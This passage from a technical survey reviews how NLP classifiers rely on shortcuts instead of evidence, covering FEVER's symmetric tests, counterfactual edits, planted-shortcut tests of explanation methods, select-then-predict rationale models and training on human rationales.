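A model that reads only the claim gets exactly half of the full set right, but 50 percent is the wrong comparison for the published scores because they leave out the original pairs. A model that answers "refuted" whenever it sees "did not", and "supported" otherwise, gets only one of the three remaining Lakers pairs right. In general, a claim-only model scores 1/3 on the remaining three pairs if its guess is right for the original pair and 2/3 if it is wrong. If its guesses are right for the original pair 79 percent of the time, as RoBERTa's are on claims alone, it should score about 40 percent. BERT's 58.3 percent is poor but well above that, so BERT used the evidence at least some of the time.

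Glockner and colleagues ran the same test on 717 pairs, the full set without the originals. The table shows F1, averaged over the two labels, for an ordinary BERT and for their models that answer from one selected sentence.

| Model | Ordinary FEVER | Symmetric FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, whole text | 90.2 | 64.5 |
| Single sentence | 90.1 | 65.1 |
| Single sentence, trained with marks | 90.7 | 67.8 |

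The single-sentence models show how a shortcut can sit inside a faithful rationale. They always read the claim together with the selected sentence. On ordinary FEVER, the version trained with marks selected a marked sentence more than 90 percent of the time, and its answer came from that sentence and the claim. Anyone checking its rationales would have concluded that it used the evidence. But the loss of about 23 points on the symmetric set suggests that the selected sentence made little difference to the answer for many claims.

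Glockner and colleagues had expected training with marks to make the model more sensitive to the evidence, since the same giveaway phrase would then occur with both relevant and irrelevant sentences. The gain over the version trained without marks was 2.7 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.7 points between training runs. Both versions also had the option of answering from the claim alone. The version trained without marks rarely did so, but a model can select a sentence and still base the label on the claim.

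Unusual text could explain part of the drop, since some of the new evidence reads oddly or contradicts well-known facts, such as a sentence that calls Telemundo an English-language network. But it probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because methods that only reduce a model's reliance on claims raise the score. When Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training examples in which a giveaway phrase occurs with an unexpected label, BERT's score rose from 58.3 to 61.6 percent.

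*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) reports a larger gain. During training, the method combined BERT's predictions with those of a claim-only model, so BERT gained little by learning to predict the label from the claim alone. This raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set by 9.8 points, to 66.3 percent, and lowered it on ordinary FEVER by about 1.5 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the claim-only model with a small, weak model, so researchers don't need to know where the shortcut is. BERT's score rose from 55.1 to 60.0 percent. The weak model scored 43.1 percent, close to what we would expect from reading only the claim.

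The symmetric set is small, has no "not enough information" pairs, and is built from claims that NSMN had labelled correctly. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a later dataset, VitaminC, that also pairs similar pieces of evidence with opposite labels. The review advises against testing fact-checking systems on FEVER alone.

### Edits that change as little as possible

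Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, applied the same idea to film reviews and SNLI. They asked workers to revise each text so that a different label became correct, without making unnecessary changes. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a girl has a tennis ball in her left pocket, and the hypothesis is that she has one in her pocket. Deleting the pocket from the premise changes the label from entailment to neutral.

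A hypothesis-only model is bound to do badly when only the premise changes, because it repeats its old answer. Its accuracy fell from 69.0 percent on the original pairs to 15.4 percent on pairs with revised premises. BERT, trained on all of SNLI, also fell sharply, from 90.4 to 54.3 percent, but it was still far more accurate than the hypothesis-only model, so it must have used many of the revised premises.

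Part of BERT's drop may come from the revised text being harder. BERT scored 66.3 percent on new pairs with revised premises after Kaushik and colleagues trained it on 3,300 pairs of the same kind. It scored 72.2 percent on original pairs after training on half as many original pairs.

The results for film reviews were quite different. A linear classifier trained on 1,700 reviews fell from 80.0 to 51.0 percent on the revised versions, while BERT fell only from 87.4 to 82.2 percent. The linear classifier had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Workers had no reason to change such words when they reversed the verdict, so the words now pointed to the wrong label. BERT had apparently learned more about the verdict itself.

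Like human rationales, these edits show which words a person thinks determine the label, and they can be incomplete. When two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5 percent on average, and by 16.2 percent for the longest reviews. Each worker found enough to reverse the label but probably not everything relevant to it. Joshi and He's *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses what happens when editors change only some of the features that justify a label. If a revised review still contains praise that the worker overlooked, a model that still labels it positive may be responding to real evidence.

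A failure on edited text also doesn't show which shortcut the model used. If a model still answers "refuted" after someone replaces the sentence about the Lakers, it could be relying on "did not", on a memory of Magic Johnson's career, or on something else in the claim.

### Planting a shortcut to test explanation methods

An explanation method that highlights the words behind a prediction might find the shortcut directly. The trouble is that methods disagree. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a film review in which one method ranks "eastwood" as the most important word, two rank it as the least important, and a fourth places it in the middle. With a natural shortcut, nobody can be sure which is right, so they planted shortcuts of their own:

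1. They chose a kind of shortcut, such as one invented word for each label.
2. They copied some real training examples, inserted the shortcut at random positions, and set each label to match it. The copies made the training set 20 percent larger.
3. They trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. They checked that the first model followed the shortcut and that the second only guessed on the same examples.
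5. They applied each explanation method to the first model and counted how many of the top-ranked words belonged to the shortcut.

The fourth step makes the test convincing. On new examples with a planted shortcut, the first kind of model was at least 99.7 percent accurate, while the second was 50 percent accurate. The shortcut was therefore necessary, and the first kind of model had learned it. That model's accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed.

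The researchers also tried two kinds of two-word shortcuts, one in which a word predicts the label only if a second word is present, and another in which the order of the two words determines the label. They tested BERT and an LSTM on two sets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. The table shows the lowest and highest precision across the datasets, where 1 means that the top-ranked words were always the planted ones.

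| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

"Gradient times input" multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the word. Integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of steps from an uninformative input to the real one. For integrated gradients, the table shows results with mask symbols as the uninformative input for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. For LIME, it shows results with 3,000 altered copies of each text.

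The simplest method, the size of the gradient, worked best for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually found only one of the two words. A gradient has many components for each word, and when Bastings and colleagues averaged them instead of measuring their overall size, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. A method's success with one-word shortcuts also did not reliably predict its success with two-word shortcuts. Gradient times input was perfect for the LSTM with one word, but its precision fell to 0.35 for one of the two-word shortcuts.

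This ranking differs from ERASER's, where LIME scored higher than gradients on comprehensiveness. The classifiers were different, and tests with planted shortcuts don't give LIME the advantage it may have in a deletion test.

Planted shortcuts are probably easier to find than natural ones, though. The planted words were new to the vocabulary, had no meaning and determined the label completely. "Did not" is an ordinary phrase that changes a claim's meaning and also occurs in claims with other labels. If a method correctly highlights it, we learn that the phrase mattered, but not whether the model compared the negated claim with the document. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that importance scores don't show a model's logic or the interactions between words, and we need that information when a shortcut is inside the rationale.

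Researchers can make planted shortcuts more natural by selecting texts instead of inserting words. In one of the three designs in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) kept mostly training examples in which an existing feature agreed with the label. They reversed this for testing, keeping only examples in which it disagreed. They did this to compare training methods. One method, which favours relationships that hold across two training sets, scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than ordinary training on the reversed data, but 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training set.

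### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied people who, unlike Bastings and colleagues, don't know which shortcut to look for. The study used only images, so its results may not carry over to text. Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photos in which one class came with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant on the tag, pattern or blur if adding it to other images switched more than 85 percent of predictions to that class.

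The explanation methods that highlight pixels could usually find the tag in images that contained it, but none of them reliably revealed the blur. They also highlighted the tag for models that didn't rely on it. For these models, the average similarity between the highlights and a perfect explanation of a model that uses only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, while two random images score well below 0.1.

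Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at images without one. On those images, the explanations of a tag-reliant model and a normal model differed somewhat, but a person inspecting a single model has no normal version to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, no group clearly rejected the shortcut-reliant model, whichever explanations it saw. With a warning, only the TCAV group did, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a model's predictions depend on a user-supplied concept, so it can only test for shortcuts the user already suspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about.

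### Finding natural shortcuts and editing them out

Another approach is to change the suspected cue and keep the evidence, the reverse of what Schuster and colleagues did. For example, someone could remove "did not" from the Lakers claim without changing its meaning, then check whether the probability of "refuted" falls. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this approach to language models that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's work. The edits move a cue but leave the error where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

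*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process, including the search for candidate shortcuts. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples where the pattern is misleading. For the remaining patterns, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the rewrites. A pattern counts as a shortcut that the classifier uses if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label.

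On MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns, of which BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Three of the patterns concern word overlap between the two sentences, which a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect. When the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction are ten times as high, yet neither model relied on this pattern. A strong correlation in a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a particular model trained on it relies on that correlation.

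For film reviews, the search found many words that predict the label, but BERT appeared to use none of the 13 that the edits could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because words of praise are legitimate evidence for the task, not a shortcut. BERT could still depend heavily on such words, because an edit that removes "great" and keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, which should keep the prediction the same. Deletion tests can also miss reliance on a word when other words provide the same evidence.

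In a check of 100 edits, 94 had kept the correct label. The edits can still change other properties of the text. When several patterns occur together, the system removes them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. The search also misses shortcuts that a short program can't express, such as topic or style.

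## Does a model that reads only its own rationale have to use evidence?

When a classifier reads a whole text, researchers have to work out afterwards which parts it relied on. A select-then-predict model should make this unnecessary, because its selector chooses a rationale and its predictor assigns a label from that rationale alone. Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model works similarly, but most models of this kind select words or phrases.

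### The selector and the predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design. Their selector reads the full text and gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. The model then draws a selection from these probabilities and hides every other word from the predictor. The two parts learn together from the labels, without human rationales, by minimising a cost:

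cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (selected words) + λ₂ × (switches)

The penalty is λ₁ for each selected word plus λ₂ for each switch, which occurs wherever a selected word stands next to an unselected one. Selecting the six-word phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from one beer review adds a penalty of 6λ₁ + 2λ₂, while selecting six non-adjacent words from the middle of the review adds 6λ₁ + 12λ₂. The λ₁ term favours short rationales, and the λ₂ term favours phrases over scattered words.

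A 145-word review has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, so calculating the average loss over all of them is impractical. Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few selections at a time and made those with lower loss more likely.

"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and palate. When the model predicted the rating for look, 96.3 percent of the selected words came from sentences about the beer's look, compared with 80.6 percent for words chosen by attention. The selector clearly found the right topic, but this measure counts anything selected from the right sentence as correct, even a comma, whether or not it expresses an opinion.

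Training both parts together is difficult, and results can vary a lot between runs. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, proposed a simpler method called FRESH, which trains the parts separately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts, and use attention or gradients to score the importance of each word.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the continuous passage with the highest total score.
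3. Train a new classifier on these selections alone.

Researchers can also train a separate selector to imitate the choices made in the second step.

### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Jain and colleagues describe FRESH as faithful by construction. Its final classifier receives only the rationale, so it is guaranteed not to use any other words. This holds even if the importance scores misrepresent the first classifier. The design of Lei and colleagues offers the same guarantee, which DeYoung and colleagues considered strong enough that they left out sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for such models.

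But the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads the whole text, and any word in it can affect the selection. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran in which the reviewer is "only disappointed that it's so short". If the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, it could classify this one as negative because of that word and then pass on only "disappointed". The rationale looks like reasonable evidence, and the predictor read nothing else, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the model's answer.

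The model's output can therefore depend on a shortcut outside the rationale, even when the rationale is faithful in the guaranteed sense. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the predictor uses the words it receives.

### How a comma can mean "positive"

The selected words don't have to look like evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure called degeneration, in which the selector predicts the label from the full text and encodes it in something trivial, such as a punctuation mark or the position of a word. The predictor learns to decode the label from that signal.

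Suppose there are 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and every review contains both commas and full stops. The presence of a comma then tells us nothing about the label. Now suppose the selector judges 90 percent of the reviews correctly and passes on a comma if it thinks the review is positive, or a full stop if it thinks the review is negative:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
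| Contain a comma | 500 | 500 |
| Selector passes on a comma | 450 | 50 |
| Selector passes on a full stop | 50 | 450 |

The predictor receives only a comma from each of 500 reviews, 450 of which are positive. It can learn that a comma means "positive" and reach 90 percent accuracy without receiving a word of any review.

Training can produce this code without anyone programming it. Early on, the selector might by chance choose commas in 260 positive reviews and 240 negative ones. The predictor can then gain slightly by treating a comma as positive, which rewards the selector for choosing commas in positive reviews more often. The penalties also encourage the code, because the penalty for selecting a comma is only λ₁ + 2λ₂, which is 5λ₁ less than for the phrase about the beer's colour.

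*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a code that is harder to notice. The selector first classifies the full text with an ordinary, opaque classifier. It then selects the three most positive words if the result is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative. The rationale will usually look convincing, but we don't know how the classifier reached its decision.

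A model whose selector encodes the answer in a comma or a full stop may still use the evidence. If the selector bases that choice on the relevant text in the review, so does the model's answer, even though the rationale is useless as an explanation. If the selector instead relies on a word like "Iran", the model uses a shortcut. The selected comma would be the same in both cases, so we would have to change the full review and rerun both parts of the model to tell them apart.

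### Signs of a code in trained models

Yu and colleagues found what looks like a partial code in a model with the original design. They trained it on short passages about the look of beers, and it tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of the passages begin with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The model's accuracy was 76.4 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for a classifier that read the full passages. But colours can be real evidence about how a beer looks, so the selections alone don't prove that the model used a code.

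Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes more directly. They gave a new classifier only the mask, not the words, and tested whether it could predict the original model's answer. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on four of their datasets.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Original design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (two labels) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
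| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

The masks often leaked information about the answer. FRESH's masks leaked less on three of the four datasets, as we might expect, because its selector gets no reward for helping the final classifier. They still leaked some because FRESH's importance scores come from a classifier that has read the whole text.

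Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a mask also reveals the length of the text, which could be related to the label without any code. In a second test, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the models' answers from the length of the selected text and its numbers of capital letters and various symbols, then did the same with the full text. For the original design, accuracy was 57.8 percent with the selected text and 51.2 percent with the full text on IMDB, and 46.8 and 41.4 percent on AGNews. Selection had therefore added a little information of this kind, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the predictor may not have used it.

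### Good accuracy with poor rationales

ERASER's results show that a selector can predict well without finding the evidence, so accuracy is not a reasonable check on its rationales. DeYoung and colleagues trained the design of Lei and colleagues with labels alone and with human rationales added to the labels. In the table, the task score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 averaged over the labels for the other datasets. Overlap is the token-level F1 against the human rationales.

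| Dataset | Task score, with human rationales | Task score, labels only | Overlap, with human rationales | Overlap, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.692 | 0.379 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.285 | 0.322 |
| FEVER | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.234 | 0.000 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.456 | 0.000 |
| CoS-E | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.331 | 0.000 |

On e-SNLI, the overlap fell by almost half without human rationales, but the task score fell by only 0.014. On three other datasets, the overlap dropped to zero and the task score barely changed. DeYoung and colleagues note that the selection had broken down during training on MultiRC and CoS-E, but the task scores alone would not have shown this.

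RoBERTa's results on claims alone suggest that a predictor can score 0.718 on FEVER without evidence if it can still read the claim.

High overlap doesn't rule out a code either. The positions of the marks in e-SNLI partly reveal the label, so a selector that imitates them well has to guess the label first. The predictor can then infer the label from the positions of the selected words. High overlap also doesn't ensure a good task score. A pair of separately trained BERT models had an overlap of 0.701 on e-SNLI but a task score of only 0.733.

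### Controlling the unselected text

To discourage the selector from using a comma as a code for the label, Yu and colleagues add a third part to the model, which is trained to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector is trained to make the predictor succeed and this third part fail. Selecting only a comma doesn't make the third part fail, because the real evidence for the label is still in the rest of the review.

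The researchers tested this on passages about how beers look, with rationales of about eight words. They also tried a selector that explicitly predicts the label before it chooses any words, which makes a code easier to develop. The table shows the percentage of labels predicted correctly.

| Model | From the rationale | From the unselected text |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Original design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
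| Original design, with control | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label predicted first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Label predicted first, with control | 85.3 | 73.6 |

A classifier that read the full passages scored 87.1 percent. The selector that predicted the label first nearly matched it with only eight words, but the text it left out was almost as informative as the full passage. Redundancy in the passages could explain part of this. But the text it left out was more informative than the text left out by random selection, which suggests that the selector was avoiding the evidence.

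Control lowered accuracy from the unselected text by 12.2 points and from the rationale by only 1.7. On full reviews, it also raised the share of selected words that people had marked, from 68.4 to 85.7 percent. The unselected text still gave 73.6 percent accuracy in the last row, so much of the evidence was outside the rationale.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector can pass on all the evidence and add a code, for instance by also selecting the first word of a positive review or the first two words of a negative one. This meets the method's requirement that the unselected text reveal nothing about the label, but the predictor can still ignore the evidence and use only the code, even though the rationale would look more reasonable than before.

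Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order instead. The model first predicts a label from the full text, so the selector can't influence the prediction. The selector then looks for words from which the same predictor gives the same label. But this shows only that the words are enough to reproduce the prediction, and they may not be what produced it. For example, Feng and colleagues reduced a question about Tesla to the single word "did", which would also pass this check.

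### Resistance to distracting text

A select-then-predict model might ignore irrelevant text better than an ordinary classifier, even if its rationales are poor explanations. Chen, He and colleagues (*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, 2022) tested this by adding to each text a sentence that did not change the correct label. For the FEVER claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the document. They compared an ordinary BERT model with two BERT-based select-then-predict models, VIB and SPECTRA. The table shows scores before and after the addition, using F1 for the question-answering dataset SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

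| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the two select-then-predict models lost less than BERT on four of the five datasets, but these models often started from lower scores. Both still scored below BERT on SQuAD after the addition, and all three models finished within a point of one another on MultiRC. Both had a clear advantage over BERT on the beer reviews, but only VIB did on FEVER.

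A small drop in accuracy is also weak evidence that a model reads the right text, because a model that answers from the claim alone loses no accuracy when someone adds a sentence to the document. SPECTRA's half-point drop on MultiRC could have a similar cause, since its original accuracy was only about two points higher than that of a larger BERT model that didn't see the paragraph.

The hotel reviews show how the selection can fail. The task was to judge the hotel's cleanliness, and VIB selected the adjective in "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" 98.5 percent of the time, but only half the time when the adjective was "old" or "new". The selector evidently picked out words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. The position of the distracting sentence also mattered on SQuAD, where VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came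 last.

On FEVER, when the distracting sentence came first, VIB was 91.1 percent accurate if it selected the marked evidence and avoided the distraction, and 73.6 percent accurate if it selected the distraction and missed the evidence. Training VIB on human rationales raised its overlap with human marks on MultiRC from 15.8 to 36.1 percent, but the share of distracting sentences it selected also rose, from 35.8 to 58.7 percent.

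Chen and colleagues got better results by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalising the selector for choosing them. VIB's accuracy on FEVER with distracting sentences rose from 82.6 to 87.0 percent, almost matching its accuracy without those sentences. The random sentences were unrelated to the claims, so the selector had learned to ignore more than the kind of text inserted during training.

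Rationales can also change when the prediction does not. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film-review sentences with close synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5 percent of these cases for one model and 22.6 percent for another. In the first model, most of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Such changes make the selector hard to understand. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match rationales to the original and edited sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, close to chance. The changes don't prove that the models used a code, though, since a sentence can contain several equally good rationales.

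Deliberate attacks have similar effects. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports that added trigger words can make selectors choose meaningless or spurious text while the predictions stay the same. Neither training on human rationales nor training the predictor to withstand attacks reliably prevented this.

### Shortcuts already in the data

Recent work distinguishes between shortcuts that are already in the data and those that the selector creates. Beer reviews contain many that are already in the data. A beer from a good brewery tends to both look and taste good, so praise for the taste predicts the rating for look without justifying it. A selector trained to pick the most predictive words may choose praise for either the taste or the look.

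Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, train the selector to focus on what remains after removing the rationale. It tries to maximise

D_KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x∖r) )

which measures how much the predicted probabilities change without the rationale. This is much like using comprehensiveness as a training goal. Removing comments about the taste should change little, because the comments about the look still determine the label, so the selector gains nothing from choosing them. It may also gain little from choosing one of two phrases that praise the look, since the other remains.

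When rationales were about 10 percent of the text, their overlap with human marks for palate rose from 53.1 percent with the best earlier method to 63.5 percent. Gains over that method in the other 17 combinations of dataset and rationale length ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 points. However, during this training the predictor reads the full text and the text without the rationale, and never the rationale alone. The original guarantee would therefore apply only if researchers trained another predictor on the finished rationales.

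*Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) takes the more direct approach of searching for likely shortcut words, then training the model to avoid selecting them. It also adds training texts in which random or related words replace the shortcuts.

### Shortcuts that the selector creates

Removing every shortcut from the data would not be enough, according to Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. Their argument is the comma example in general form. A trivial feature t can be unrelated to the label in the dataset and still predict it once a selector g has chosen what to show:

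p(positive | t) = p(positive), but p(positive | t, g) > p(positive)

In the example, the first two probabilities are 0.5 and the third is 0.9. The correlation is real in the selected texts the predictor learns from, but checking the original data for shortcuts would not reveal it.

Liu and colleagues' first experiment is less convincing than their argument. They trained a selector to pick 10 percent of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training data, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned trivial patterns. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had mainly memorised its training examples. The full-text predictor may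 also have scored poorly because it was not trained on such fragments.

The proposed solution adds an attacker, which selects text that makes the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a comma means "positive", the attacker can select a comma from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to give both labels a probability of 0.5 for the attacker's selection, so the comma no longer works as a code. The attacker usually succeeded against the original design, though some of that success may have come from real evidence, since a negative review can contain praise. After this training, it succeeded only about half the time.

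The method improved overlap with human marks in all nine tests on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. On hotel reviews rated for service, overlap rose from 33.5 to 47.1 percent while accuracy fell from 97.5 to 97.0 percent, so accuracy again did not reflect the difference in rationales.

Small gains in overlap are hard to interpret because the original design's results vary so much. With rationales of about 10 percent of the text, its overlap for beer appearance was 48.8 percent in this study and 60.0 percent in the 2024 study by some of the same researchers. The new method's 57.8 percent falls between the two. The 2025 text experiments also used only one random starting point. In the 2024 study, the original design's overlap for aroma had a standard deviation of 21.7 points across five starting points.

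Training a selector to improve prediction also does little to make it find all the evidence. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a review in which the writer calls the food delicious and says they like it very much. Either statement is enough for a positive label, so adding the other barely improves the prediction. Liu, Deng and colleagues instead reward selections that produce a strong response inside the network, measured by the length of the vector representing the selected text. They report better overlap with human rationales.

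*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) combines the basic design with knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another. Its selector still reads the full text, and the usual objective still rewards it for accurate predictions and short rationales. The selector can achieve both just as well with a private code as with real evidence.

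## Does training on human rationales make a model use the evidence?

If a model doesn't use the evidence that people marked, an obvious remedy is to train it on those marks. A model that learns to use evidence instead of a shortcut should improve most on new kinds of data, where the shortcut may no longer predict the label. For example, a classifier that recognises arguments by the vocabulary of the minimum-wage debate will struggle with another topic unless it learns what arguments have in common.

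Training on human rationales can have three effects that are easy to confuse. The model may label more texts correctly, its explanations may more closely match the text that people marked, or its output may depend more on that text. Only the last effect means the model uses the evidence more, and each effect can occur without the others.

### How to teach with rationales

The simplest method is to add each rationale to the training data as a separate short text with the same label as its source document. For example, the rationale "extraordinarily horrendous" would become a two-word negative review.

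Another method also trains the model to predict which words or sentences people marked. In a select-then-predict model, the selector learns to imitate the marks while the predictor learns the labels.

A third method, often called explanation regularisation, adds a penalty when the model's importance scores differ from the human marks:

cost = label error + λ × difference between the scores and the marks

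The scores are often attention weights, and λ controls how much the penalty matters. Suppose an annotator marks "dull" and "lifeless" in "a dull and lifeless film". The target is then 0.5 for each marked word and 0 for the other three. If the model spreads its attention evenly, with 0.2 on each word, the average difference from the target is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2)/5 = 0.24. Training reduces this difference by moving attention to the marked words. With all three methods, the trained model must label new texts without human marks.

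### Closer matches without better answers

Carton, Kanoria and Tan used the second method with two BERT models, one to select words and one to predict the label. The table shows accuracy, then the F1 of the selected words against the human rationale where there is one.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Selector without marks | Selector with marks | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 / 22.2 | 67.0 / 46.5 | 71.2 / 57.1 |
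| FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 / 22.6 | 90.7 / 68.4 | 91.5 / 81.2 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 / 40.6 | 87.8 / 58.7 | 90.1 / 59.6 |

On MultiRC, training with marks doubled the overlap but did not improve accuracy. On e-SNLI, overlap rose and accuracy fell.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan then penalised the selector more for missing a marked word than for adding an unmarked one, and had it choose whole sentences. They also tried tagging words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones. The best of 72 variants beat ordinary BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC and 1.3 on FEVER, but the small gain on e-SNLI was not significant. However, the predictor in these variants reads the full text along with the tags. Carton, Kanoria and Tan acknowledge that this gives only a weak guarantee that the model uses the selected words.

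They also tried ignoring unhelpful rationales during training, meaning those from which the model predicted the wrong label. This made no difference on MultiRC and reduced accuracy on the other two datasets.

A model can also select the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. One FEVER claim calls Legendary Entertainment a subsidiary of Warner Bros. Pictures, but according to the document, Legendary has been a subsidiary of Wanda Group since 2016. The best variant selected this evidence, which lowered its overlap score because the annotator had not marked it, but the variant still answered "supported".

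### Gains on new kinds of data

The main evidence for explanation regularisation comes from tests on data unlike the training set. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BigBird on short film-review texts from SST, using several versions of the penalty. None significantly improved accuracy on other SST texts, but on longer film reviews from another dataset, an attention penalty raised accuracy from 89.8 to 96.2 percent. For models trained on e-SNLI, a penalty on gradient-based scores raised F1 on MultiNLI from 46.2 to 55.3.

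The film-review gain may be smaller than it looks, because the results without the penalty varied widely and each average came from only three runs. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) used the same kind of model and penalty with 15 runs in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. Average F1 on the longer reviews rose from 91.0 to 93.1, and the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4. They observe that much of the improvement came from fewer runs generalising badly.

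The gain also doesn't seem to require people to mark the evidence in each text. Joshi and colleagues replaced the human marks with general lists of sentiment words. Under the gradient-based penalty, accuracy on the longer reviews was 95.8 percent with the lists and 95.5 percent with the marks. The model may have benefited from a hint that sentiment words matter, and that hint would not help much with a FEVER claim.

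In 2025, Kamp and colleagues made a broader comparison using six datasets, which covered argument detection, film reviews, hate speech, inference between sentences, grammatical phrases and names. Some datasets had several versions, making 14 settings in total. In each setting, they trained four small models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) with and without a penalty on attention in the last layer.

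| Model | Settings with a higher average F1 | Consistent gains |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

A gain is consistent here if its whole 95 percent confidence interval lies above no change, and a loss is consistent if the whole interval lies below it. The penalty consistently lowered F1 in six of the 56 combinations of model and setting. These intervals are rough because each is based on three runs.

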